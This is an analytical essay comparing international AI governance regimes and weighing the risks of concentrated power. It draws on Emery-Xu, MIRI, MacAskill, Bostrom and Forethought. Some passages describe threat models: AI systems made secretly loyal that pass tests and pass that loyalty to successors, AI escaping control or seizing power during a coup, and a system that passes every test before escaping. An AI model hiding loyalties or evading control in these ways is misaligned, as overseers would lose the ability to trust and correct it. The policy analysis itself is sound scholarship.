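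Emery-Xu and colleagues call the AI version of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "NPT+". Leading states would stop advanced chips and model weights from reaching others, agree among themselves on how to use AI, and compensate the countries they excluded. A country without its own frontier models might get cheap access to someone else's over the internet, without holding a copy.

They consider this the most feasible of the regimes that could restrain armies because it requires the least from the strongest states. The club's members keep what they have, and nobody inspects their most sensitive sites. Goods crossing a border are also easier to monitor than work inside a laboratory. Cheating does less damage, since a tenth nuclear power changes the military balance far less than the first did. Suppliers can also start without the consent of the countries they exclude, as the United States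 did with its chip controls.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held up fairly well. About 190 countries belong to it, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises, can veto penalties.

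Clubs of this kind tend to weaken when danger seems to recede. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee known as CoCom. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is a looser group of 42 states that share information and coordinate their controls on weapons and related technology. Excluded countries resent the disadvantages of going without restricted goods, and companies inside the club want to sell to them. Powerful governments are also tempted to overlook violations by their friends.

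AI would be harder to contain than nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb and aims to detect the diversion of that much within about a month if it is in a readily usable form. Restricting AI chips would cost the economy much more than restricting plutonium, because banks, hospitals and universities all use the chips, while few people have an ordinary use for plutonium. A thief can also copy model weights without removing anything, whereas stealing plutonium requires moving it.

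Membership is another difficulty. A working club would have to include both the United States and China, because each can build frontier AI and could supply it to others. China is currently the main target of American export controls, but the United States would have to accept it as a permanent member and cooperate with it in denying the technology to everyone else, including American allies.

Even a club that fully prevented proliferation might not be safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation is enough only if the incentive to take risks eventually levels off. With nuclear weapons, it levelled off once each superpower could survive an attack and strike back. More warheads then added little, and the superpowers were able to agree on reductions. If each improvement in AI keeps bringing a further military advantage, the club's members will keep racing, and two careless developers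 may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### A verified ban on superintelligence

Limits that bind the leading states would address this danger. The most detailed current draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence until development could proceed without catastrophic risk. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

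The draft's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It prohibits training a new model with more than 10^24 operations, or further training an existing one with more than 10^23. Developers would have to declare initial training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations and accept monitoring. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as much computation as the ban would allow. The draft would therefore stop companies from training any more models on the scale of those people already use.

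Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared and monitored facility. A training run on 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach the threshold for monitoring and about five years to reach the threshold for prohibition. The limit would therefore make it very slow to train a large model in secret.

As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems without crossing a fixed threshold. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

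A ban on research would be the hardest part for a democracy to accept, because it would treat some discoveries as dangerous even if a student made them alone on a laptop. American law has a precedent in the "born secret" doctrine, which classifies ideas for building nuclear weapons from the moment someone has them. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that it is still unsettled whether the doctrine is constitutional, and that regulating software raises similar free speech problems. AI researchers also far outnumber weapons designers, and many of their discoveries have harmless uses.

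To enforce the agreement, members would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed or would take too long, members could sabotage or seize AI hardware, or destroy it by military force, even if the country targeted had never joined. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the proposal to deter bids for superintelligence by threatening sabotage, except that the threshold for action would be public and inspectors would supply evidence of a breach. Members would still have to decide whether to attack a nuclear power, and a published threshold would not make such an attack much less dangerous.

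An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows from both the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. The chemical convention is probably the better precedent, because it applies the same prohibition to every member, including the great powers. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, and the governing council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member has ever made such a demand, perhaps for fear of provoking one in return. Inspectors have nonetheless confirmed that all declared stockpiles were destroyed.

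Emery-Xu and colleagues think such precedents offer less hope than they seem to, because great powers have given up weapons mainly when they had an alternative. Nuclear weapons already did what biological weapons might have done, and British analysts judged at the time that biological weapons would have a "negligible" extra deterrent effect. The superpowers signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, when the technology did not work well, and the United States left it once the technology looked more promising.

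The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counts against this argument, because it limited battleships, the most powerful weapons of their day, for more than a decade. But navies were still free to build cruisers, submarines and aircraft, and did so. The treaty also limited numbers, whereas MIRI's draft would prohibit a technology that nobody yet has. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, though a state that believed nobody could control it would be giving up less.

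Emery-Xu and colleagues say governments considering any such agreement would want to know how soon they could detect a breach, how long the violator would need to gain an advantage, and whether they could stop it in time. Governments would also want to know where they would stand if the agreement collapsed. A cap holds back the leader and lets others catch up, so a collapse could leave several states close together and all tempted to rush. This gives the leading state a reason to refuse and suggests that agreement would be easiest before any state gets far ahead.

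Scher and colleagues themselves say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

### An Intelsat for AGI

A group of states could build AGI together instead of prohibiting it. The philosopher William MacAskill describes one way to do this in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by the British research organisation Forethought. His model is based on Intelsat, an international organisation that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites.

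The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, together with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and later superintelligence. Members could train a model using more than 10^27 operations only if the project approved and they accepted checks that the model was not learning to automate AI research. That threshold is a thousand times MIRI's. Reaching it in three months would take about 320,000 H100s.

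MacAskill would invite China to join the project, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would not accept that. He also leaves Taiwan out of the founders, to make Chinese participation more likely, though Taiwan could join later. Countries that stayed outside and did not train frontier models would receive a share of the profits, cheap access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would cut off AI-related trade with countries that stayed outside and did train frontier models.

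The United States would own 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and newcomers could buy the remaining 23%. Votes would be proportional to equity, but companies and individuals who bought shares would have none. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes.

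The two-thirds rule protects the allies less than it appears to. If non-voting owners held more than 22% of the equity, the American 52% would make up two-thirds of the remaining votes, and the United States could make major decisions alone too. MacAskill's summary of the plan would prevent this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but his draft treaty omits this condition. The allies' influence would depend largely on whether the final treaty included it.

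MacAskill adds physical safeguards in case the United States tries to take over the project. Half of the computing power would be in other member countries, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide the means of unlocking them among the founders, so that at least six would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect a stored copy, but a model has to be decrypted to run, and whoever controlled the building where it ran might be able to take it.

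If any founder could use the switches alone, New Zealand would have more power to stop the project than its votes give it. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the note, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept giving every founder that power. He mentions a milder arrangement in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

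The real Intelsat offers some support for the voting system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60% of the votes, and the rules prevented its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% of the votes to come from other members, which meant at least some European support. On budgets, contracts and a few other matters, this requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Australia, Canada and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, Europe could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

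In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. The special majorities may have given the allies influence, or the members may simply have agreed about most satellites, and the voting record cannot show which. Stronger evidence is that the United States kept its promise to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, it accepted a 40% cap on its share of the votes and gave up control of day-to-day management.

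Intelsat also worked quickly. Governments set it up two years after an American law authorised negotiations, and its satellites covered the world by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States could have built the network alone, but it chose to work with partners, partly because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and partly because satellites needed ground stations in other countries.

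But the United States gave up its majority after it had already chosen the kind of satellite it wanted, and when it expected its technological lead to shrink anyway. A lead in AGI might grow instead. MacAskill's treaty is also meant to be temporary, with permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AI improved as fast as he thinks possible, a country that controlled the project could become far stronger than the others within those five years and have little reason to accept a smaller share. Forethought acknowledges that a growing American lead might make the United States less willing to trade away later influence.

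Intelsat was never a worldwide monopoly. The Soviet Union set up a small rival in 1971, regional systems followed, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. Militaries had their own satellites throughout. None of this mattered much for telephone calls, but a rival AGI project or a secret military one would defeat much of the purpose of a joint international project.

MacAskill calls his specific proposals "almost certainly off-base" and says he does not plan to continue this line of work. He worries that the project would be slow, badly run or open to abuse of power. Since first writing the note, he has also become less sure that the project is desirable at all. He now thinks it more likely that a rapid acceleration driven by better software would be fairly muted, and that companies would make AI follow human intentions for ordinary commercial reasons.

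The plan would also speed up AI at first. MacAskill suggests training runs three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be, so that the project gets far enough ahead to slow down at dangerous moments. He would accept having AGI sooner in exchange for that control. Governments outside the project, however, would see the larger runs as an American-led attempt to win the race.

### An international monopoly

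In the most centralised design, one body that answers to all the major powers would control AI itself or something essential for making it. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. This goes well beyond the "CERN for AI" that some people advocate, because CERN, the European physics laboratory, shares expensive equipment among its members but does not prevent others from doing physics research.

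Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that giving an international body a monopoly on large data centres would require less invasive monitoring than verifiable limits on how countries use their own. To verify such limits, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, and they may learn secrets in the process. Under a monopoly, they need only check that no other large data centres exist. The body might also get so far ahead that nobody thought it worthwhile to compete, which would further reduce the need for checks.

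This would require states to give up some of their sovereignty. A government would depend on a body it did not control for a technology that its economy and army might need. It would also have to trust that body not to abuse its power or fall under a rival's influence. How far the monopoly would reduce the need for inspections depends on how capable an AI system must be to do harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that if modest systems could help to design biological weapons, the world would need some form of global monitoring as well as the monopoly.

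The idea comes from the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, which the American government published in March 1946. Much of it was the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. The authority would license countries to use less dangerous materials.

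Lilienthal's panel concluded that there was "no prospect of security" in a ban that relied on inspection. Nations would still run plants that they could turn to making weapons, and inspectors would have to judge their intentions. If the Authority owned everything dangerous, a national uranium mine would be a violation in itself. The panel also wanted to spread the plants among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own territory would not gain a monopoly.

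President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it. In the version he announced on 14 June 1946, punishment for violations would be certain, and there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and each would punish violations under its own laws.

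In 1946, the American and Soviet governments disagreed about timing, because each wanted the other to take the first irreversible step. The United States had about nine bombs. The Soviet Union had none, but Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits and give up its programme while the United States still had its bombs. If the plan had then collapsed, the Americans would have kept their weapons and the knowledge of how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

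The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have required foreign officials to search Soviet territory for uranium and run part of Soviet industry. This was a threat to a secretive dictatorship, because officials looking for uranium could also find military targets. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared sites but refused international ownership. The American government did not think such inspections could reveal a hidden programme.

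At the time, most members of the United Nations sided with the United States, so the Soviet Union expected to lose votes in any new authority. Its main protection was its veto in the Security Council. Acheson thought Baruch had picked a needless fight over the veto. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to choose between accepting the breach and going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

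On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect without the agreement of the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action. Negotiations continued until 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

A better order of steps and a softer line on the veto might have removed some Soviet objections, but probably would not have been enough, because Stalin had already decided that he needed a bomb. Truman felt little urgency. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that he insisted the Soviets would "never" develop the weapon, although Oppenheimer had argued convincingly that they soon would.

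An AI monopoly would face the same problems. The leading country would have to hand over its models and chips before it could be sure that others had done so, and its engineers would still know how to build more. Inspectors would have to look for hidden data centres in China and the United States. Both countries would want a veto over the new body, and either could then block it from acting in an emergency. MacAskill avoids much of this by building his project around allies, but this leaves the most important rival out of the founding agreement.

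Some conditions are more favourable to the monopoly than they were in 1946. A few companies already make nearly all advanced chips, so the monopoly would have an obvious supply to control. AI development may also tend to concentrate, because models are expensive to train but cheap to use, which favours developers with the most customers.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest safeguards that were not available to Baruch. Large training runs might require digital keys from several governments, so that no government could start one alone. The international body could also put its data centres where any major power could destroy them with conventional weapons if the others seized control of it. This might reassure governments, but it would also let a government destroy the data centres because it wrongly believed that others had seized control.

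### The designs compared

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say which of their three regimes would work best. They recommend steps that would help with any of them, above all better ways to track advanced chips. The regimes can also be combined. Certification could cover civilian AI while the leading powers negotiated separately about military systems. Any limit on development would need some control over the spread of chips.

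| Design | What is decided jointly | Who can block | What it could control | What it could not control | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Company policy, through shareholder votes | The host government; large shareholders | The company's own conduct; who shares the profits | Rival companies and armies | Publicly traded multinational companies |
| Certification of countries | Minimum standards for civilian AI | A large enough group of members; big markets can ignore penalties | Products and services that cross borders | Military AI and secret internal use | ICAO |
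| Non-proliferation | Who may have advanced chips and weights | Any major supplier that keeps selling | The number of states with frontier AI | Racing within the club; models already released | Non-Proliferation Treaty and IAEA |
| Verified ban | Limits on training and research | The United States or China, by staying out | New frontier models, including those of the leading powers | Existing models; small-scale research that nobody detects | Chemical Weapons Convention |
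| Intelsat for AGI | Development, release and profits | The United States; four of the nine founders on major decisions, if the founders' condition applies | Frontier development in member countries | Rivals that refuse to join | Intelsat |
| International monopoly | All development of the most dangerous AI | Any great power, by refusing to join or through a veto | Frontier development everywhere | Hidden projects; harm from weaker models | Baruch Plan, which failed |

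## What are the dangers of concentrating control over AI?

Designs that could restrain every country's AI, such as a verified ban or an international monopoly, would also give some person or group the power to enforce rules on every country. If they abused that power, there might be nobody able to take it away. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known reason for wanting such power despite the danger, though it does not conclude that anyone should have it.

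### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In his main thought experiment, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. If bombs had been easy to make, Bostrom thinks, people would have destroyed many cities for money, for revenge or just to see what would happen.

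Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and states also have a wide range of motives, and a few are willing to destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

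He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's example | A counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few people with extreme motives cause it | Home-made nuclear bombs | AI that helps amateurs design pathogens |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something destructive or very risky | Nuclear weapons that make a first strike safe for the attacker | A race to superintelligence |
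| 2b | A great many people each gain from an action that does slight damage | A climate far more sensitive to greenhouse gases | Companies that each hand more decisions to AI |
| 0 | Well-coordinated people misjudge a hidden risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A system that passes every test and then escapes control |

Bostrom himself gives the race to superintelligence as a possible case of Type 2a, because a leading developer may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to a less careful rival. The other AI examples apply his definitions.

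Type 1 would require the most intrusive response. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use a city-destroying technology whatever the penalty. In a world of 8 billion people, that would be more than 8,000 people. Police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss at least eight, which is too many if one person can release a disease that kills billions.

Persuading some potential attackers to change their minds would not help much. Nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to lie anywhere across four powers of ten, halving the number of potential attackers would reduce the risk by only about 7.5%. Bostrom estimates a reduction of 5% or 10%.

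He therefore imagines a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around their neck. AI would analyse the recordings in real time and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. He also expects that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. That would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners if there were 8,000 plotters.

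If one country refused to monitor its citizens, every other country would be exposed. Type 1 may therefore need strong global governance as well as policing, and an international body might have to impose surveillance on a country whose constitution protects privacy. Type 2a mainly needs global governance, because domestic surveillance does little to prevent a war between governments. Bostrom thinks surveillance could even make such a war worse by strengthening the states that fight it.

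Bostrom does not recommend building this system. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. He writes little about the system's drawbacks, which he takes to be well known, and gives no overall verdict. He does warn that a surveillance system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch it on. But waiting is also risky, because such a system would take years to build and a discovery might give only days of warning. He suggests that anyone who wants to act could start with partial measures, such as closer monitoring of biology laboratories.

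In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies to Nick Bostrom that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases produces bad policy, as lawyers say it produces bad law. In the comments on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, one participant notes that very good vaccines or protective equipment could stop an engineered disease without mass surveillance. Another replies that Bostrom never said surveillance was the only solution.

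Hanson's demand for data is reasonable, though a sudden discovery might come without a steady trend before it. His objection also mainly concerns Type 1. A race between the United States and China belongs to Type 2a, and stopping it would take reliable agreements between a few governments and companies. The case for restraining frontier AI therefore doesn't necessarily justify watching everybody, but it would if small groups could build dangerous systems with ordinary computers. Falling training costs make that more likely each year.

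### Tyranny without rivals

Fear of a world state is much older than AI. In "Toward Perpetual Peace" (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows. He thought a single state that absorbed all the others would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. Kant preferred separate states, despite the danger of war between them, and hoped they would form a voluntary federation.

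The economist Bryan Caplan worries instead that a world tyranny might not collapse. In a draft of his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", which he quoted on Econlib (2005), he asks why past totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Outside enemies defeated Nazi Germany after less than 13 years. Less zealous successors softened the Soviet and Chinese regimes. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to open its economy after Mao's death.

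Rival countries also make succession harder for a totalitarian state. If it shuts out foreign influences, it falls behind other countries, but if it lets its future leaders see those countries, they may lose faith in the system. A world state would not face this dilemma, because there would be no freer or richer country to see. Caplan concludes that the main political danger is movement towards world government, and that the main technological danger is anything that helps dictators solve the succession problem.

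A world state would also leave its victims nowhere to go. In the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), the law professor Ilya Somin, who supports globalisation, argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Leaving saved them from the regime and showed everyone else how badly it was doing.

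In a passage from his finished chapter, quoted on Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, estimates the risk of a very long-lasting totalitarian regime at below 1% over roughly the next century. Spread evenly over a thousand years, Caplan's 5% is about 0.5% per century, so the two estimates are closer than they look. Neither has much evidence behind it. Caplan, who says he has never lost a night's sleep over the danger, admits that his estimate involves guesswork.

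A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, puts the chance that a world government would lead to global totalitarianism within a century or two of its creation at far below 50%. The post argues that even a small chance is a reason to hesitate before creating one.

A well-meaning world authority could also make a mistake that nobody else could correct. The geographer Jared Diamond contrasts China with Europe in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). China's imperial court ended its ocean voyages in the 15th century, and because one court ruled the whole country, no Chinese port could continue them. Columbus could ask Spain for ships after Portugal turned him down. If one body set the safety tests for every AI system in the world and its tests missed a danger, every country would miss it. If its rules were needlessly strict, nobody would learn which medicines a more permissive country might have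 found. Bostrom acknowledges this problem and calls a world order with one government a "single point of failure".

People might also not accept such a body's right to rule them. Bostrom notes that it would be further from ordinary people than a national government, and could drift from their interests without their noticing. In a world assembly with seats in proportion to population, a country of 10 million would have about one vote in 800. Even if all its citizens opposed a decision on AI, they could have almost no influence on it. Somin expects voters to understand even less about a world government's work than about their own government's, which would make the world government harder to hold to account.

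### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Even a ruler who owns every weapon in a country needs people to use them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Bostrom notes that at one point they held all three briefcases that controlled the country's nuclear weapons. The coup still failed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

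In *AI-enabled coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove a check on rulers' power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse, leak plans or work slowly. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate. The argument concerns future systems that outperform human experts at tasks such as military planning, hacking and weapons design.

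Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways control over AI could help a small group seize power. The most open way is to build AI systems that obey one leader. An army might replace some soldiers with machines for good military reasons, and put the head of state at the top of the chain of command. Human soldiers, who have sworn to uphold the law, might refuse an order to arrest the opposition, but machines designed only to follow orders would carry it out.

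A group could also make AI systems secretly loyal to itself. Such a system would work normally and pass its tests, but would serve the group when the group needed it. If AI systems helped build their successors, they could pass this loyalty on. An army or a government might therefore deploy thousands of systems without knowing whom they really served.

The remaining route is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI company, or a few officials working with it, might keep the best models for themselves. Millions of copies could then plan, hack and design weapons for them, while courts, other parts of government and journalists would have only weaker systems to help them notice and respond. The group would not need much popular support, because AI could do the work for which earlier plotters needed followers.

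AI could also weaken the three forces that, according to 80,000 Hours, brought down earlier dictatorships: external competition, internal resistance and the problem of succession. A large technological lead could remove the threat from foreign rivals, and surveillance could find dissidents before they organised. A dictator might leave an AI system in charge, with instructions to pursue the same goals after his death. Error-correcting software could keep those goals from changing as the system copied itself, whereas Stalin had no such control over his successors' beliefs.

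A dictator would find it difficult to use AI to keep power for centuries. He would need AI that reliably did what he wanted for that long, which nobody knows how to build. He would also have to overcome resistance at home and abroad, and new technology could help resisters communicate. 80,000 Hours estimates that a ruler who tried would have about a 5% chance of success, assuming success was technically possible.

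A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that using AI to seize power is also dangerous for the plotters, because they have to trust the AI and cannot easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, the coup would give it a good opportunity to take over. Preventing AI-enabled coups is therefore partly the same task as preventing loss of control over AI, and a government that handed its army to machines would increase both risks.

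### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

The group with exclusive access might be an entire AGI project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first such project, whether run by a company, a country or a coalition, could in practice become the world's government, even if nobody planned it.

Forethought's argument starts by assuming that developers can make AGI follow the goals they choose. Somebody then has to decide what those goals are and who settles unclear cases. The obvious choice is the governing board of the project that builds the AGI, which would then control the behaviour of the AGI and of any systems it built. Forethought also supposes an intelligence explosion, in which AI that can do AI research improves itself faster and faster until it becomes superintelligent. Unless others quickly intervened, the project would gain a decisive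 strategic advantage. It might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building superintelligence. Whether to share that power would be the project's choice.

How likely this is depends on the intelligence explosion, which would have to be fast, continue for long enough, and take place mostly inside the project, with little help from outsiders.

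A simple calculation shows why the first two matter. Suppose one project is six months ahead of its nearest rival and both improve at the same rate. If capability doubles every year, the leader will be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every month, the leader will be 64 times as capable. But if the monthly doubling stops after four months, the leader will be at most 16 times as capable, and the rival will catch up by the tenth month, which would give the leader a few months to turn a temporary lead into permanent power.

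Anyone whose help the leader needs during those months can demand a share in the results. Suppliers of chipmaking equipment could withhold parts, and other governments could threaten war unless they received a copy of the model. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and could take it over. A national project would face opposition mainly from other countries. A coalition would be the hardest to stop, because it might include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer outside enemies.

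Bringing more governments into an AI project makes it harder for one leader to seize the project, but easier for the project to dominate everyone else. Forethought accepts a greater risk of domination to reduce the risk of seizure by one leader. If the project might become a world government, Forethought would prefer that several democracies run it under a temporary agreement, with large benefits for outsiders and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It says that it holds these views weakly and that they do not settle whether such a project would be desirable overall.

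Forethought's reasons for leaving out non-democracies are open to challenge. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the army. Among the countries most likely to join a project, the figure was 31%. It also argues that moving from a single ruler to a coalition representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while extending the coalition to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only 80.

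But most of humanity would be in the last step. A government in Africa or South Asia would have little reason to accept that excluding its citizens was a small loss, and it might well see the coalition as an empire. China would have even more reason to object, and more power to resist. Forethought itself expects that the prospect of a world government would make outsiders more likely to steal models, neglect safety or attack data centres.

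The argument also fails if any of its main assumptions is wrong. Forethought says the AI might instead escape control, obstacles might slow progress enough for competitors to catch up, or governments might coordinate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about a decisive advantage also apply here, since physical weapons take time to build and rivals can copy a leader's models. Nobody knows how fast, long or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out an extreme one.

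### One Western project or several?

Some people want to merge the leading Western companies' work on AGI into a single project so that they stop racing one another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that this would probably do more harm than good.

Merging Western AI developers into one project would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Teams within the project could still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies without a merger. Competition also has benefits, because rivals examine one another's products and may publish safety research to look more responsible.

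The effect of merging American AI projects on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining their chips could increase the United States' lead, giving it more time to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might merge its own projects in response, or try to slow the American one by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy could also reduce that lead. And if the American government had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find a later pause hard to defend.

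Concentrating AI development in one project could also improve or worsen security. The project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would be a more valuable target, and foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder.

It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have the expertise to notice that a rival has hidden something in its models, and a reason to expose it. Competition also pushes them to sell their best systems to the public, while a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself. A single project would work more closely with the American government, so the two would be less independent and might restrain each other less. Forethought accepts that a single project could have rules against abuse, but asks what would stop it from ignoring those rules once it had become extremely powerful.

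The conclusion depends heavily on how likely each disaster is. Suppose, as an illustration, that a merger would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 5%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger reduces it by two percentage points but adds three points of dictatorship risk. If the takeover risk starts at 40%, the merger reduces it by eight points and is clearly worthwhile. Forethought estimates the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals at below 10%, which is lower than many others' estimates, and doubts that a merger would reduce the takeover risk by much.

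Some supporters of a merger reply that it will happen anyway, so governments should design it well and start early. Forethought is not convinced. Rising costs will leave fewer developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both survive. Governments can also control AI companies without merging them. For example, an American government order made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026. The order also shows that having several companies offers limited safety, because companies that are independent of one another may still be controlled by the same government.

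Forethought thinks that how well a project is run probably matters more than whether there is one project or several. Its analysis considered only Western projects. An international body that included China could remove the rivalry that makes a merger so risky in that analysis, but the body would then have no foreign competitor to restrain it.

### Would power concentrate anyway?

Power could still become concentrated if nations refused to build strong international institutions. If the first AGI project could dominate the world, an uncontrolled race would also end with a single company or government in charge, and it might not have to share its decisions with anyone. Members of a joint project could at least object to one another's plans. Bostrom similarly argues that a careful surveillance system begun in calm times might prevent frightened governments from building a worse one in a crisis.

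The reply assumes that the race will have a single winner, and it weakens as that becomes less likely. If tyranny over the whole world is the only danger considered, an international monopoly is safer than a race when its own chance of becoming a tyranny is below the probability of a single winner multiplied by the probability that this winner becomes a tyrant. Suppose a single winner would have a 50% chance of becoming a tyrant. The monopoly's risk would then have to be below 15% if the probability of a single winner is 30%, and below 2.5% if it is 5%. People who expect slow progress and many competitors therefore have good reason to fear the monopoly more than the race.

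An agency that only counted chips and checked training runs would also be very different from a world state. It would have no army, no power to tax and no say over schools or religion. Bostrom stresses that his argument supports only the ability to settle disputes that would devastate civilisation if left unsettled. Somin, who opposes world government, says the world's problems can be solved without one. Caplan's argument is about uniting countries under one government. Independent states that signed an inspection treaty would still be rivals, and people could still flee from one to another.

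This defence works well for certification and inspection, but less well for the more centralised designs. MIRI's proposed ban would let members seize or bomb data centres in countries that never joined, and would restrict what researchers may study. A body that decided who could have advanced chips would have influence over every bank and hospital that needed them. An international monopoly on AGI might have a charter limiting it to safety research, but it would own systems that could do much more. If those systems gave it a decisive advantage, member states could no longer enforce the charter.

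A narrow international mandate also does not protect people from their own governments. To comply with a treaty, a state may need new powers to monitor its companies, laboratories and researchers, and it could use those powers against critics. Bostrom's argument does not rule this out, since he says a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will on the rest could in theory meet the need for stability.

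The danger of an AI-enabled coup also remains. An agreement that capped frontier training might delay the systems that plotters would need, but if it let armies automate with existing models, a president could still replace soldiers who might refuse an order.

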